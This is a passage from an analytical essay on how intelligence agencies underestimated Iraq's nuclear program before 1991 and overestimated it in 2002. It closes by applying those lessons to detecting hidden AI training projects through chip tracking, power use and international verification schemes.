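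Two other warnings are better documented. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iraq Used American-Built Plant to Develop A-Arms*, intelligence agencies told senior officials as early as June 1989 that Matrix Churchill, a company outside Cleveland, was a front in Iraq's worldwide arms-buying network. The Los Angeles Times (1992) also reported, from documents released by a congressman, that State Department experts warned Secretary of State James Baker on 19 July 1990, two weeks before the invasion of Kuwait, that Iraq was working on nuclear weapons and recommended stricter export controls.

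Meanwhile, the Commerce Department was approving many exports to Iraq. According to CNS, the German magazine *Der Spiegel* counted 500 American permits for dual-use exports, worth $728 million, between October 1986 and August 1990. In February 1990 the department approved a large computer for an Iraqi military research project, although the Pentagon had banned its delivery in 1986. The Wisconsin Project's *Licensing Mass Destruction* describes two applications that Commerce approved by itself within ten days, although it should have referred them to the State Department under the rules on missile technology.

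A few purchases for a bomb program would have been hard to pick out among hundreds of permits, and the permits would not have included the generators for the separators.

Other parts of the government were helping Iraqi scientists. In August 1989 the Pentagon and the Energy Department invited three Iraqis to a conference on detonation in Portland, Oregon, according to the Wisconsin Project. Speakers discussed HMX, an explosive well suited to nuclear weapons, and flyer plates, which help shape shock waves. Inspectors later found both at Iraq's main site for developing the bomb. This may have been the symposium where the Al Qaqaa scientists asked about krytrons.

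### A question about a magnet at CERN

Iraq could learn a lot about EMIS from the calutron research that the United States had published from 1949 on. The same ISIS study describes how Iraq concealed even its requests for books and reports available in libraries. Hamza explained that anyone who ordered them through the IAEA "might get asked questions".

André Gsponer, who was a physicist at CERN, believes that one inquiry did reveal the plan. According to Gsponer and Hurni, an Iraqi engineer visited CERN in the spring of 1979 and asked Klaus Freudenreich, who was in charge of a large magnet in the NA10 experiment, for details of its construction. Jaffar, who had worked with Freudenreich a few years earlier, had sent the engineer.

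The engineer claimed to be interested in using such a magnet to store energy, but energy storage would have required a superconducting magnet, and the one at CERN was conventional. Freudenreich mentioned the contradiction to Gsponer, who knew that the wartime American plant had arranged its magnets and separators in closed ovals to save iron. The NA10 magnet took the same idea further. Its six iron wedges were arranged like the segments of an orange, and each of the six gaps between them could have held a separator. Gsponer concluded that Iraq was probably interested in electromagnetic separation.

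Little of this was written down at the time. In 1980 Gsponer wrote, in a draft paper for a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, that Iraq "recently showed strong interest in the technology of large magnets". Several scientists and disarmament researchers saw the draft. Gsponer then cut the whole chapter containing that sentence before sending the paper to the delegations, partly because the draft had no reference for the claim. Gsponer also feared that it could endanger people at CERN, at a time of violent attacks on Iraq's nuclear program. The sentence appeared in print only in 1995, after the calutrons had become public knowledge.

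The rest of the story depends on memory, and some details have changed between accounts. In 1995 Gsponer and Hurni described a visit by one engineer. Gsponer (2001) wrote in *Iraq's calutrons*, a follow-up with the same main title, that several engineers had approached Freudenreich repeatedly. Erkman and colleagues mention "a few Iraqi engineers" in the preface.

The physicist responsible for the magnet also confirmed the visit, in an April 1995 newspaper article that Erkman and colleagues reprint. The physicist did not think it was significant, because the information was already public and the engineer had apparently not seen the original plans. Other CERN scientists were hostile to the article. The Nobel laureate Jack Steinberger called Gsponer's stories about military use of CERN "pure invention", but Gsponer replies that the critics disputed few of the facts.

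Hamza provides some independent support. In a 1999 interview that Gsponer quotes, he said Iraq had looked for magnet design software in the 1970s for its EMIS work. According to Hamza, Jaffar brought back CERN's entire library of programs in 1974, and Iraq later sent people to get more. Hamza is not always reliable, but his account fits the work on magnets and ion sources that Iraqi scientists were doing in the 1970s.

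The visit therefore probably reflected an interest in EMIS, but it is much less clear that Iraq already had a plan to use it. The study that ranked EMIS first dates from 1981, and Iraq eventually chose a different magnet that was much easier to build. The evidence does not fully support Gsponer's later claim to have discovered in 1979 Iraq's "intention" to use calutrons.

An intelligence officer who heard about the visit could easily have dismissed it. CERN was open to scientists of every nationality, and Jaffar had published 12 papers on particle physics between 1967 and 1976, so contact with former colleagues was normal. The explanation about energy storage was suspicious, but only someone who understood magnets would have noticed, and that person would also have had to think of calutrons.

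Some American specialists might have done so. Gsponer cites unpublished American studies from the late 1970s that concluded a country could secretly use calutrons to turn LEU into HEU. Combined with those studies, the visit would have been a good reason to watch for Iraqi orders of large iron castings. By itself, it was weak evidence of a weapons program. Gsponer came to doubt its importance too. During the Gulf crisis he did not believe that Iraq could have made much progress towards a bomb, and the news about the calutrons in July 1991 came as a shock.

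Gsponer and Hurni suspect that Western intelligence agencies knew about the EMIS program before the war and used the inspections to hide that they had known. They doubt anyone could have missed such a large effort, and point to President Bush's prewar warnings about an Iraqi bomb. But those warnings were about the safeguarded reactor fuel. American planners also left Tarmiya off their list of nuclear targets, which would be very strange if they had known what it was.

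### Trainees, informants and builders

The CIA's 1985 count of Iraqis with foreign nuclear training covered only France and Italy. Those who went to France studied reactor operations or nuclear science, while those who went to Italy worked on reprocessing, fuel fabrication, materials testing, isotope production and maintenance. No category covered enrichment. The CIA saw the Italian training as further evidence that Iraq wanted to reprocess spent fuel. The count left out Jaffar, whose background was in British universities and at CERN.

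Later training was more closely related to enrichment, but the paperwork concealed this. In October 1989 the German export office approved a project on industrial pipelines by Interatom, whose courses Iraqi centrifuge engineers attended. According to CNS's summary, *Der Spiegel* reported that Interatom then changed the project to include experts on "uranium enrichment plants". The company denied having supplied Iraq with nuclear experts or technology.

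A few foreigners saw the centrifuge work and talked about it. Bruno Stemmler said the test stand he had seen was good only for elementary tests of a rotor, and Walter Busse thought Iraq needed five more years to develop a working centrifuge. Both judgments supported official forecasts of slow progress. But Stemmler had supplied Iraq with classified designs, and both men had advised its engineers, so they had an obvious reason to play down the program.

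Informants inside Iraq were scarcer. American experts talked to a defector about calutrons, almost certainly in June 1991, when other newspapers reported the defection. The *Nucleonics Week* report in CNS's collection gives the date as June 1990, which would mean that Washington knew about calutrons before the war, but this appears to be a misprint. The United States and Israel had also stopped sharing nuclear intelligence after the Osirak raid, and resumed only in 1990.

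Some reports from people were wrong or garbled. Israeli sources told *Nucleonics Week* that their military intelligence had reported 26 centrifuge casings, which may be how the rumor of 26 working centrifuges started. In January 1991 a spokesman for a Kurdish party in northern Iraq was "absolutely sure" that a site in the Qarachoq Mountains was a nuclear plant. By June, American officials had not confirmed any reports of nuclear plants in that region.

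The United States may have missed a chance to place an observer near Jaffar. The Harvard physicist Richard Wilson, whom Gsponer quotes, visited Iraq in 1982 and brought back Jaffar's request to borrow separated rare-earth isotopes from the Oak Ridge laboratory. Wilson thought a scientist could have accompanied the isotopes and reported to any intelligence agency. The US government refused the loan because nobody wanted to appear to be helping Iraq. Gsponer suspects that Jaffar was trying to establish a link with Oak Ridge, where wartime calutrons were still running, but the request also made sense for ordinary physics research.

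Tarmiya's Yugoslav builders knew the site better than any other outsiders. Their firm built all the buildings and the electricity supply to Iraqi requirements, according to Davis and Kay. Its engineers must have known about the underground power line and the enormous load it was to carry, and could have described both. They would have had more trouble explaining the plant's purpose, because the Iraqis began installing the separators only in 1990. No declassified estimate mentions any information from them. Ash Sharqat had no foreign builders who could have provided similar information.

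## Why the sources shared an error in 1991, and the opposite error of 2002

Before 1991, analysts who studied photographs, export records, inspection reports and informants' accounts all missed Iraq's electromagnetic program, and they mostly agreed about what Iraq could do. In October 2002, most American intelligence agencies agreed that Iraq was rebuilding a nuclear program that it had abandoned. Several official inquiries have since linked the two mistakes.

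### Five explanations of the underestimate

A common explanation is that analysts thought EMIS was obsolete, but this accounts for at most part of the error. The former CIA analyst Pollack recalls in *Spies, Lies, and Weapons* (2004) that the agencies learned from the war that Iraq would use technology Westerners considered crude and out of date. The CIA's reviews of 1983 and 1985 support this explanation, because they covered reactors and lasers but not EMIS. But some American specialists had concluded in the late 1970s that a country could use calutrons in secret, and analysts could have learned this by asking them. The explanation also cannot account for why nobody found the centrifuge sites at Rashdiya and Al Furat.

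The belief that Iraq depended on foreign help, and would not risk losing it, had more effect on the forecast dates. It was right about centrifuges, which needed German help, but wrong about EMIS, the method Iraq had advanced furthest.

Analysts also expected Iraq to make plutonium, but this can explain only why they were slow to start looking for enrichment plants. By 1990 they had turned their attention to centrifuges, and they still missed EMIS.

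The main lesson the agencies seem to have drawn from the war was that Iraq was skilled at deception. Pollack lists this among the war's lessons, describing the Iraqis as "superb at concealment and deception". Iraq did go to great trouble to disguise Tarmiya, but it needed little skill to buy generators for the separators, because export controls did not cover those generators.

The remaining explanation is political. Washington favoured Iraq in the Iran-Iraq War, and officials had little reason to press Baghdad about its nuclear work. The agencies still took Iraq's nuclear ambitions seriously. According to the National Security Archive, a Washington research group that publishes declassified documents, a CIA survey of December 1988 described chemical weapons as Iraq's "short-term fix" and nuclear weapons as "the long-term deterrent".

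Political sympathy may have caused the agencies to miss some leads in the 1980s, but low priority was probably not the main cause of their error. The estimates barely changed after Iraq became an enemy in August 1990, despite months of intense attention. In March 1991 a CIA study still concluded that Iraq could probably develop nuclear weapons in the late 1990s, if it secretly acquired foreign technology.

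The beliefs about EMIS and foreign dependence probably misled analysts the most, because each reinforced the other. Analysts who thought Iraq needed foreign help watched its foreign purchases. They looked for goods suited to reactors and centrifuges, so they did not recognize the purchases for EMIS. From what they did see, Iraq still seemed to be struggling to get started.

According to the *Case Study* (2005) of the presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb, the agencies judged in November 1990 that Iraq was unlikely to have a weapon until the late 1990s because they had not detected a formal, coordinated weapons program. They treated their failure to find a program as evidence of how far Iraq had got.

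### Why agreement misled

Failing to find something is evidence that it is absent, but the strength of that evidence depends on how likely the searchers were to find it if it was there.

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that a country has a large enrichment program nobody knows about. Five sources report, and all five have found nothing. If the program exists, each source had a 50% chance of finding nothing. If it does not exist, each had a 95% chance of finding nothing, since sources sometimes raise false alarms. When n independent sources find nothing, the chance that the program exists is:

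(0.10 × 0.5ⁿ) / (0.10 × 0.5ⁿ + 0.90 × 0.95ⁿ)

For five sources this is 0.0031 / (0.0031 + 0.6964), or about 0.4%. The analyst could reasonably stop worrying.

Now suppose all five sources would miss the program for the same reason, for example because they are looking for centrifuges and it uses magnets. If one source misses it, the other four will too, so the five reports are worth only one as evidence. With n = 1, the chance that the program exists is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.855), or about 5.5%. That is twelve times the first answer, although the analyst has the same five reports.

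If sources looking for centrifuges were equally likely to find nothing whether or not a magnet program existed, their reports would not change the 10% at all.

In 1990 analysts had evidence of an Iraqi weapons program, so the example applies only to whether Iraq had another large enrichment effort unknown to them. Agreement between governments and independent experts added little evidence on that question, because most of them assumed that Iraq was using centrifuges. A source that did not depend on this assumption, such as the engineer who defected in 1991, was more informative than several that did.

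### The aluminum tubes

For most of the following decade, American agencies were fairly cautious about Iraq's nuclear program. According to the Silberman-Robb commission, JAEIC judged in 1994 that Iraq was determined to rebuild the program in secret but had not yet begun. In October 1997 the committee estimated that Iraq would need five to seven years to make enough material for a bomb, assuming some foreign help. It had no firm evidence that Iraq had started, and admitted it could not be certain whether that period had begun.

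UN inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, which gave Iraq more opportunity to work in secret. Two years later, the agencies still thought Iraq had not taken major steps to revive its nuclear program.

That judgment began to change in March 2001, when the agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy tubes made of 7075-T6, a high-strength aluminum alloy. They obtained samples after authorities abroad seized a shipment. The CIA concluded that Iraq most likely wanted the tubes for centrifuge rotors. The Energy Department, which had more expertise in centrifuges, thought they were more likely meant for the bodies of 81-millimeter artillery rockets.

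The evidence for rockets was strong. The tubes had exactly the same dimensions, including wall thickness, as those Iraq had used in its Nasser 81 rocket, and were made of the same alloy, which Iraq had declared to the IAEA in 1996. The Energy Department had circulated the rocket's dimensions in August 2001. But the US Army's National Ground Intelligence Center, the government's main authority on conventional weapons, called the tubes a poor choice for rockets. Its two main rocket analysts later said they had not known the Nasser 81's dimensions.

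The CIA could have checked the tubes against the specifications of the Medusa, the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied. One of its officers suggested getting the specifications in the late summer of 2002, but the agency refused in early September, saying it had already judged that the tubes were for centrifuges.

Tests at the Oak Ridge laboratory showed that rotors made from tubes of this diameter could enrich uranium, but inefficiently. Iraq's best centrifuge of 1990 could do four to five times as much work. Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 of the less efficient machines to make material for one bomb a year, and it was trying to buy enough tubes for 100,000 to 150,000. The Energy Department pointed out that no country secretly seeking a bomb had ever run so many.

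CIA analysts replied that Iraq would build what it could, even if it was not the best design. They noted that the tubes resembled the rotors of the Beams centrifuge, the design Iraq had abandoned in 1989. The Energy Department answered that even Beams himself had never got the design beyond a pilot plant.

Tests of the tubes' strength did not settle the argument, and a former senior intelligence official told the commission that they had been "like throwing a lighted match into gasoline". A CIA contractor spun one tube at 60,000 revolutions per minute. Further tests in January 2003 initially suggested that the tubes were too weak, but the CIA blamed the test equipment. The contractors then supplied corrected results that fit the agency's view, but the Energy Department was not persuaded.

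### The estimate of October 2002

The agencies completed a new NIE, *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction*, on 1 October 2002. Most of them judged with "moderate confidence" that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program and would probably have a weapon within the decade, though not before 2007 to 2009. They called the tubes "compelling evidence".

They also pointed to Iraqi attempts to buy magnets and balancing machines, the reassembly of former nuclear staff, and activity at suspect sites. The commission found this evidence thin and partly wrong. For example, the NIE said that many workers at a planned magnet factory had come from the old centrifuge program, but they had come from the EMIS program.

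The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented on both main points. It thought the tubes were probably for rockets and that the evidence showed at most a limited effort to revive the program. The Energy Department agreed about the tubes but still joined the majority in concluding that Iraq was rebuilding. It relied on other evidence, including a report that Iraq had sought uranium in Africa. No other agency gave that report much weight.

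The commission thought the Energy Department's position made little sense, because the tubes were the main evidence of a revival and the department had rejected that evidence. The department's analyst denied that anyone had applied pressure, but conceded that the department "didn't want to come out before the war" and say that Iraq was not rebuilding.

The same two departments had dissented from the 1989 estimate, and their judgment then was probably slightly worse than the majority's. Someone deciding in 2002 whom to trust based on past results would have had a small reason to discount them.

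The public saw little of the disagreement. The CIA released an unclassified version of the estimate on 4 October, a week before Congress voted on the use of force. The Carnegie Endowment (2004) argues that this version misrepresented the intelligence agencies' own findings. According to the National Security Archive (2013), a Senate committee reached a similar conclusion because the CIA had removed caveats, cautious wording and dissents.

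Senior officials simplified the timetable further, much as they had in November 1990. The NIE estimated that Iraq would need less than a year if it could get weapon-grade material from abroad, which the agencies considered very unlikely, and five to seven years if it had to make its own. Pollack collected speeches in which President George W. Bush and others mentioned only the shorter estimate. None of the statements was false, since the speakers included the condition about foreign material, but they did not say how unlikely that was.

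After the invasion in March 2003, the Iraq Survey Group searched for the program that the NIE had described. It concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear program in 1991, had not tried to revive it, and had become less able to do so. Saddam had remained interested in resuming the work after sanctions ended.

The group found that rockets best explained the tubes, although Iraq had asked for stricter manufacturing standards than its rockets seemed to need. It had also accepted lower-quality tubes from its own factories. Former officials said that engineers had tightened the specifications to improve the rockets' accuracy, or to look as if they were solving the problem for a demanding boss. Jaffar, the former head of the enrichment program, said that making a centrifuge from the tubes would have been possible but impractical.

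### When no evidence can lower suspicion

Iraq had told the truth about the tubes, but the Army's center dismissed its explanation as "a poorly disguised cover story". The CIA told policymakers that it had little information on Iraq's weapons programs partly because Iraq was hiding them so well. It wrote in the unclassified version of the NIE, quoted by the Iraq Inquiry, that Baghdad "hides large portions" of its weapons work.

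The commission concluded that in some quarters the centrifuge theory had become one that "literally could not be disproved", because analysts attributed evidence against it to Iraqi deception.

The earlier example shows the problem with this. Suppose the analyst now decides that the country is so good at hiding things that each source would have a 95% chance of finding nothing even if the program existed. The chance would be the same if there were no program, so the reports are no longer evidence either way. The estimate would stay at 10% no matter how many clean reports came in.

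An analyst might sometimes be right to discount clean inspection reports. Iraq had deceived inspectors for years, and Kerr, Wolfe and colleagues write in *Issues for the US Intelligence Community* (2005), a review for the CIA by former senior officials, that nobody can convincingly show the absence of dangerous work under a secretive and devious regime. But if clean reports mean nothing, they should leave the estimate unchanged. In December 2000 the agencies had thought Iraq was not taking major steps to rebuild its nuclear program, so the possibility of successful hiding should have made them less certain of that view without leading them to conclude that Iraq was rebuilding.

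Analysts who read every Iraqi answer, even a denial, as a sign of a program also could not learn anything by asking. Before Iraq answers, the chance an analyst gives to a program should equal the average of the chances after each possible answer, weighted by how likely each answer is. If a denial would raise the chance, some other answer would have to lower it. But an admission would have raised it too, and silence would have looked like hiding.

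Iraq's own conduct made this mistake easier. It secretly destroyed equipment and documents in 1991 and later had trouble proving that they were gone. *Misreading Intentions*, an internal CIA review completed in January 2006, concluded that Iraq had changed course after Hussein Kamel defected in 1995 and that most of what it said from the end of that year was accurate. According to extracts published by Time, analysts took "clumsy but genuine Iraqi moves toward transparency" as further proof of Iraq's skill at concealment.

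Saddam also had reasons to be evasive other than hiding a bomb program. In June 2004 he told an American interrogator that he had been afraid of Iran. According to a CBS News retrospective, he hid his disarmament from the Iranians but assumed that the CIA was good enough to discover it and that Washington would then lift sanctions.

People who had worked inside Iraq were no less suspicious. In the late spring of 2002, Pollack attended a meeting in Washington with nearly twenty former UNSCOM inspectors. Someone asked whether anyone doubted that Iraq was running a secret centrifuge plant, and nobody did. Three thought it was also running a secret calutron plant. The inspectors had learned from the same experience, so their agreement was much weaker evidence than twenty independent opinions would have been.

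### Did the shock of 1991 cause the error of 2002?

There is good evidence that analysts feared repeating their earlier mistake. The Silberman-Robb commission found that the discoveries of 1991 strongly influenced American assessments for years afterwards. It quotes the National Intelligence Council, which oversees National Intelligence Estimates, as saying that analysts worried in 2002 that "they may again be facing a surprise similar to the one in 1991".

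The argument over the tubes suggests one way this fear affected their judgment. In 1991 analysts learned that Iraq was willing to use an inefficient method, EMIS, that Western experts had ruled out. Ten years later the Energy Department told them that the tubes would make inefficient centrifuges, and the CIA replied that Iraq would build what it could. After EMIS, that reply must have sounded more convincing than it should have. The commission does not draw this connection, but it reports that CIA and DIA analysts discounted the rocket explanation because they did not want to be fooled again.

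A British review of the Joint Intelligence Committee's work, led by the former senior civil servant Lord Butler, reached a similar view. It found that assessments tended "to be coloured by over-reaction to previous errors", according to a press report reproduced by Global Policy Forum. The review also warned that worst-case estimates could lose their caveats and become accepted wisdom.

However, this finding applies less to nuclear weapons than to chemical and biological ones, where the reviewers thought the committee's work was weaker. In December 2000 the committee still believed that Iraq would need at least five years to make a nuclear weapon, and probably longer. It later noted that no definitive intelligence linked the tubes to a nuclear program. British analysts had been shocked in 1991, as the Americans had, but they were more careful about the tubes.

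The CIA's internal review also only partly supports the idea of overcorrection. It says that once a party has proved to be an effective deceiver, "that knowledge becomes a heavy factor" for analysts, but it is referring to Iraq's whole record of deceiving inspectors, including what emerged in 1995. Pollack likewise thinks Kamel's defection that year hardened opinions. By about 1994, UNSCOM had believed that it had largely disarmed Iraq, and its inspectors were shocked to learn how much they had missed.

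Analysts may also have thought the prewar forecasts were further off than they were, because they had learned an exaggerated account of how close Iraq had been to a bomb. Pollack writes that Iraq had been six to twenty-four months from a workable weapon, and the British committee concluded in October 1991 that Iraq could have had one by 1993. Both estimates put the bomb earlier than the separators' production records suggest.

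Timing is the main problem with the overcorrection thesis. For ten years after the shock of 1991, American agencies did not conclude that Iraq had revived its nuclear program. A separate analysis by the Carnegie Endowment (2004) found that their picture of the program seems to have been generally accurate until 2002. Pollack, however, recalls that during his time at the White House, from 1999 to 2001, intelligence officials persuaded the Clinton administration that Iraq had revived its weapons programs. For the nuclear program, the December 2000 assessment is better evidence than his recollection of briefings, which may not have distinguished what Iraq was doing from what it could do.

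The discovery of the tubes gave analysts physical evidence that seemed to confirm their fears. They had also lost the best way to check such evidence when the inspectors left. Pollack explains that when a defector named a site, UNSCOM used to go and look. After 1998, the CIA often had to compare one defector's story with another's.

### Bad sources and political pressure

Unreliable informants misled analysts more about biological weapons than about nuclear ones. Almost all the American evidence for mobile biological weapons factories came from one Iraqi engineer, known as Curveball, who made it up. The Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures* (2004) reports that the Butler review also criticized British agencies for relying too much on questionable informants. On the nuclear program, American agencies had very few informants of any kind, and the CIA and DIA went wrong mainly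 in their technical analysis of objects they could examine directly.

Kerr and colleagues found that American intelligence reports often described the same informant in different ways, so analysts thought they had several sources when they had one. This fault could have affected any of these subjects. It is the reverse of the mistake with the five clean reports. Suppose an analyst sees a 10% chance that a program exists, then receives a report that is three times as likely if the program exists as if it does not. The chance rises to 25%, but if the analyst counts that report as three independent ones, it rises to 75%.

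The story that Iraq was buying African uranium rested on bad documents. A foreign intelligence service had told the CIA that Niger had agreed to sell Iraq 500 tons of uranium, and in October 2002 an Italian journalist gave the US embassy in Rome papers about the supposed deal. The State Department's intelligence bureau soon doubted that the papers were genuine, but the CIA did not examine them properly for months, which was a serious failure. However, only the Energy Department had relied much on the story in concluding that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program.

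The evidence on political pressure is mixed. The Silberman-Robb commission found no evidence of it and reported that analysts universally denied changing a judgment because of it. Kerr and colleagues also play it down, arguing that policymakers deferred to the agencies on technical questions. But analysts who gave way to pressure might not admit it, or even notice. Friends in the intelligence agencies told Pollack that officials demanded sentence-by-sentence justifications of any analysis they disliked and sent analysts newspaper columns to respond to.

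Others think politics came first. Prados (2008), in *PR Push for Iraq War Preceded Intelligence Findings*, notes that the CIA had a draft of its public paper on Iraq's weapons in July 2002, before anyone had requested the NIE. The same month, the head of British foreign intelligence reported after talks in Washington that "the intelligence and facts were being fixed around the policy".

*Wilful Blindness or Blissful Ignorance?*, a study of American policy on Iraq's disarmament, traces the problem back to 1991. It argues that after the Cold War successive administrations needed a new adversary to justify military spending, and that from the mid-1990s they were committed to removing Saddam. In this atmosphere, it argues, nobody in Washington considered that the nuclear inspections might have succeeded. That last claim goes too far, since the agencies repeatedly reported in the 1990s that they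 saw no firm evidence that Iraq had revived the program. But the study is right that the commission did not examine how policymakers used the intelligence.

Pressure for war is unlikely to have led the CIA to its theory about the tubes, because the agency began to form it in 2001, well before the campaign for an invasion. That pressure may have made the theory harder to abandon in September 2002, when the agency declined a chance to check the Italian rocket. It also explains better than the memory of 1991 why the public version lacked the caveats and why the Energy Department was reluctant to say that Iraq was not rebuilding.

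The shock of 1991 probably made analysts ready to believe in a hidden program, but it did not make the mistake of 2002 inevitable. The State Department's analysts knew the same history and still asked for better evidence.

### What inspectors reported in early 2003

Inspectors returned to Iraq in late November 2002 with wider powers than they had in the 1990s. On 7 December, Iraq submitted a 12,000-page declaration that said it had no banned weapons programs. American officials quickly rejected it.

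The IAEA could now investigate the questions that analysts had argued about from a distance. Its inspectors concluded that Iraq had probably wanted the tubes for its 81-millimeter rockets, as the State and Energy departments had thought. When the agency received the Niger papers from the United States, it immediately saw that they were forgeries. They had faulty letterheads and forged signatures, and one referred to "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday.

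On 7 March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, told the Security Council that after three months of inspections the agency had found no evidence or plausible indication that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons program.

Pollack says that one lesson analysts had drawn from 1991 was that inspections were "inherently flawed", because Iraq had completely fooled the inspectors before the Gulf War. But the inspectors in 2003, unlike the earlier ones, could go to undeclared sites, question Iraqi engineers and compare what they found with the records of the old program, so a clean report from them was much stronger evidence.

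The CIA still maintained that the tubes were for centrifuges when the invasion began on 19 March. In early April the agency withdrew its three original reports on the Niger deal.

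## What the case implies for judging hidden AI work from outside

Companies train the most capable AI models in data centers, using tens of thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months to train a single model. A state might try to hide such a project altogether, as Iraq hid Tarmiya. A well-known company, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, might have unreleased systems well ahead of its public ones. The search for a hidden data center involves looking for buildings, power and equipment. Judging a known company's unreleased systems is more like assessing Iraq's separators in 1991, when inspectors knew where the machines had been but misjudged how well they had run.

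### The traces a large AI project leaves

Chip sales are probably the most useful trace of hidden AI work. Nvidia designs most of the chips that developers use for large training runs, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of these. Sales records therefore give a rough idea of how much computing a country could have. The closest Iraqi equivalent is the order for magnet cores, but many foundries could cast those, and export controls did not cover them. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, although it has changed the rules several times. Sales records show much less about what happens after delivery, because a buyer can resell the chips, rent them to a customer abroad, or run any program on them.

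A large project could stay hidden even if records were good. If a country has 5 million advanced chips and officials can account for 98% of them, the missing 2% is 100,000 chips, about as many as the largest training clusters had in late 2024.

Tarmiya's 175 MW substation could have supplied nearly 135,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip that dominated training in 2023 and 2024, before accounting for cooling. A server with eight H100s draws up to about 10 kW, or 1.3 kW per chip. A rack of 72 chips from Nvidia's later Blackwell generation draws roughly 125 kW, or a little over 1.7 kW per chip, so the substation could have supplied about 100,000 of them. Each Blackwell chip does more than twice as much training arithmetic as an H100, so the same amount of computing now takes a little over half the electricity. An analyst who infers computing from power therefore has to know which chips a site uses.

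American analysts knew of Tarmiya but did not work out its purpose. Today, a 175 MW load could belong to a metal smelter or an ordinary commercial data center, and the data center might look exactly like one training a secret model.

Large data centers are easy to see because they have long halls, rows of cooling units, backup generators and often their own substations. The research group Epoch AI has published estimates of the power of big American sites since 2025, partly by counting cooling equipment in satellite images. This is good evidence that outsiders can measure such sites, but weaker evidence that they could find a hidden one, because the owners had announced many of the sites it studied.

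Nearly all the electricity a chip uses ends up as heat, so a 130 MW cluster must shed about 130 MW of heat. That heat is a sign of how heavily a site's chips are being used. At Tarmiya, the eight finished separators needed only about a ninth of the power planned for the main hall. A data center with most of its racks empty would likewise use little power, give off little heat, and look unimportant. A full data center gives off similar heat whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

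Tracking an AI project's hiring resembles the CIA's count of 414 Iraqis with foreign nuclear training. Hiring can show which skills a project needs, and if several well-known chip or AI specialists left their jobs for an unnamed employer, that would be a good reason to look further. But the CIA's count covered the wrong specialties and left out Jaffar, the most important person in the program.

The Office of Technology Assessment listed a sudden drop in papers by a country's physicists among the signs of secret nuclear work. But AI companies often stop publishing to protect themselves from competitors, so an AI laboratory's silence is only weak evidence of a secret state project. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, for example, it did not disclose the model's size or how it was trained.

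### Would anyone find a hidden data center?

Researchers who study how to verify an AI agreement disagree more about what a violator would do than about the technology. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) expect that without restrictions, large training runs will probably take place in a few large data centers, which outsiders already find. If an agreement banned large runs, violators would probably spread the work across many smaller sites, and improvements in distributed training are making this easier. Scher and Thiergart give a 5,000-chip site as an example, and twenty of these would hold 100,000 chips. If the chips were H100s, each site would draw about 6.5 MW, less than half of what Tarmiya's eight separators may have used without attracting attention.

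They therefore recommend tracking chips and the supply chain instead of relying on finding secret buildings. Inspectors could visit declared data centers, count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. Alternatively, each chip could prove roughly where it is by how fast it responds to servers around the world. The second method needs no visits, but someone who extracted a chip's cryptographic key could fake its location.

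Inspectors would also need to know what declared chips were doing. One method, compute accounting, works much like the IAEA's accounting for uranium. A cluster of 10,000 chips has 21.6 million chip-hours available in 90 days. Its operator would declare every job, and a verifier would re-run a sample in a data center that both sides trusted. If the confirmed jobs used nearly all the chip-hours, too few would remain for a forbidden training run. Another method is to limit the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 could have fast links inside it and a very slow link to the outside, which would be enough for answering questions in text but not for joining a large training run.

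Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, are more hopeful that states could eventually verify an agreement with confidence. In this working paper, mostly by researchers at RAND, they split the task into four checks:

- Developers trained and ran their declared models as they say.
- Those models have the properties the rules require.
- Known data centers have no unexplained computing time.
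- Nobody has a hidden data center or a large scattered collection of chips.

Before 1991 the IAEA did only the equivalent of checking declared work in Iraq. Only the last check on the list would have caught Tarmiya.

The paper proposes six layers of verification. Three are technical: security features in the chips, devices that tap the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure quantities such as power. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The paper treats satellite images as a less robust supplement. Baker and colleagues describe the layers as largely independent, and argue that each could verify compliance on its own if states fully developed it.

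The Iraqi case casts doubt on how independent the three human layers would be, because a state that tells few people about a project and watches them closely makes whistleblowing, interviews and recruiting informants all harder. Until 1995 Iraq usually offered inspectors one spokesman per technical subject, and interviews became much more useful after Hussein Kamel left the country. But a single defector identified the electromagnetic process, which years of photographs had not revealed, so even one human layer can be very valuable.

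None of the technical layers is ready. Scher and Thiergart think verification is probably feasible even if states need it very soon, but only with strong political will and some participation by the inspected countries. They say most of the methods they cover need years of research, and that physical access can often substitute for these methods. Baker and colleagues also expect that violators could bypass the chip features and monitoring devices until researchers make substantial progress.

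### Surprises about China

Outsiders have recently misjudged national AI capacity even when nobody was hiding it. On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones at reasoning. A week later Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day. Yet in late December DeepSeek had published a detailed paper on the underlying model, which anyone could have read, as with the American calutron reports. DeepSeek reported using 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia had designed to comply with export controls, and said that renting them for the final training run would have cost about $5.6 million.

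Guesses about DeepSeek then went wrong in both directions. Many people took $5.6 million as the cost of the whole effort, although the paper's figure excluded the cost of earlier research and experiments. The head of an American AI company said that DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s, but offered no evidence. Expectations for the next model were too high. In February 2025, the press reported that DeepSeek aimed to release R2 by May. It had not appeared by August, when the *Financial Times* reported that the company had struggled to train it on Chinese-made chips.

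Another surprise concerned chipmaking equipment. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a team in Shenzhen had built a prototype of an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, which prints the finest patterns on advanced chips. Only the Dutch company ASML sells such machines, and its chief executive had said in April 2025 that China would need many years to develop the technology. According to Reuters, the team included former ASML engineers and had finished the prototype in early 2025. The machine generated the necessary light but had not produced a working chip. The government was aiming for working chips by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

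The Reuters account relied on unnamed sources, so it is less certain than DeepSeek's achievement, which anyone could test by running the model. If it is accurate, Western forecasters underestimated how quickly China could build a prototype. That would not mean China is close to mass production, just as Tarmiya's eight running separators did not mean the plant was close to its planned output.

### What OpenAI's pretraining record revealed

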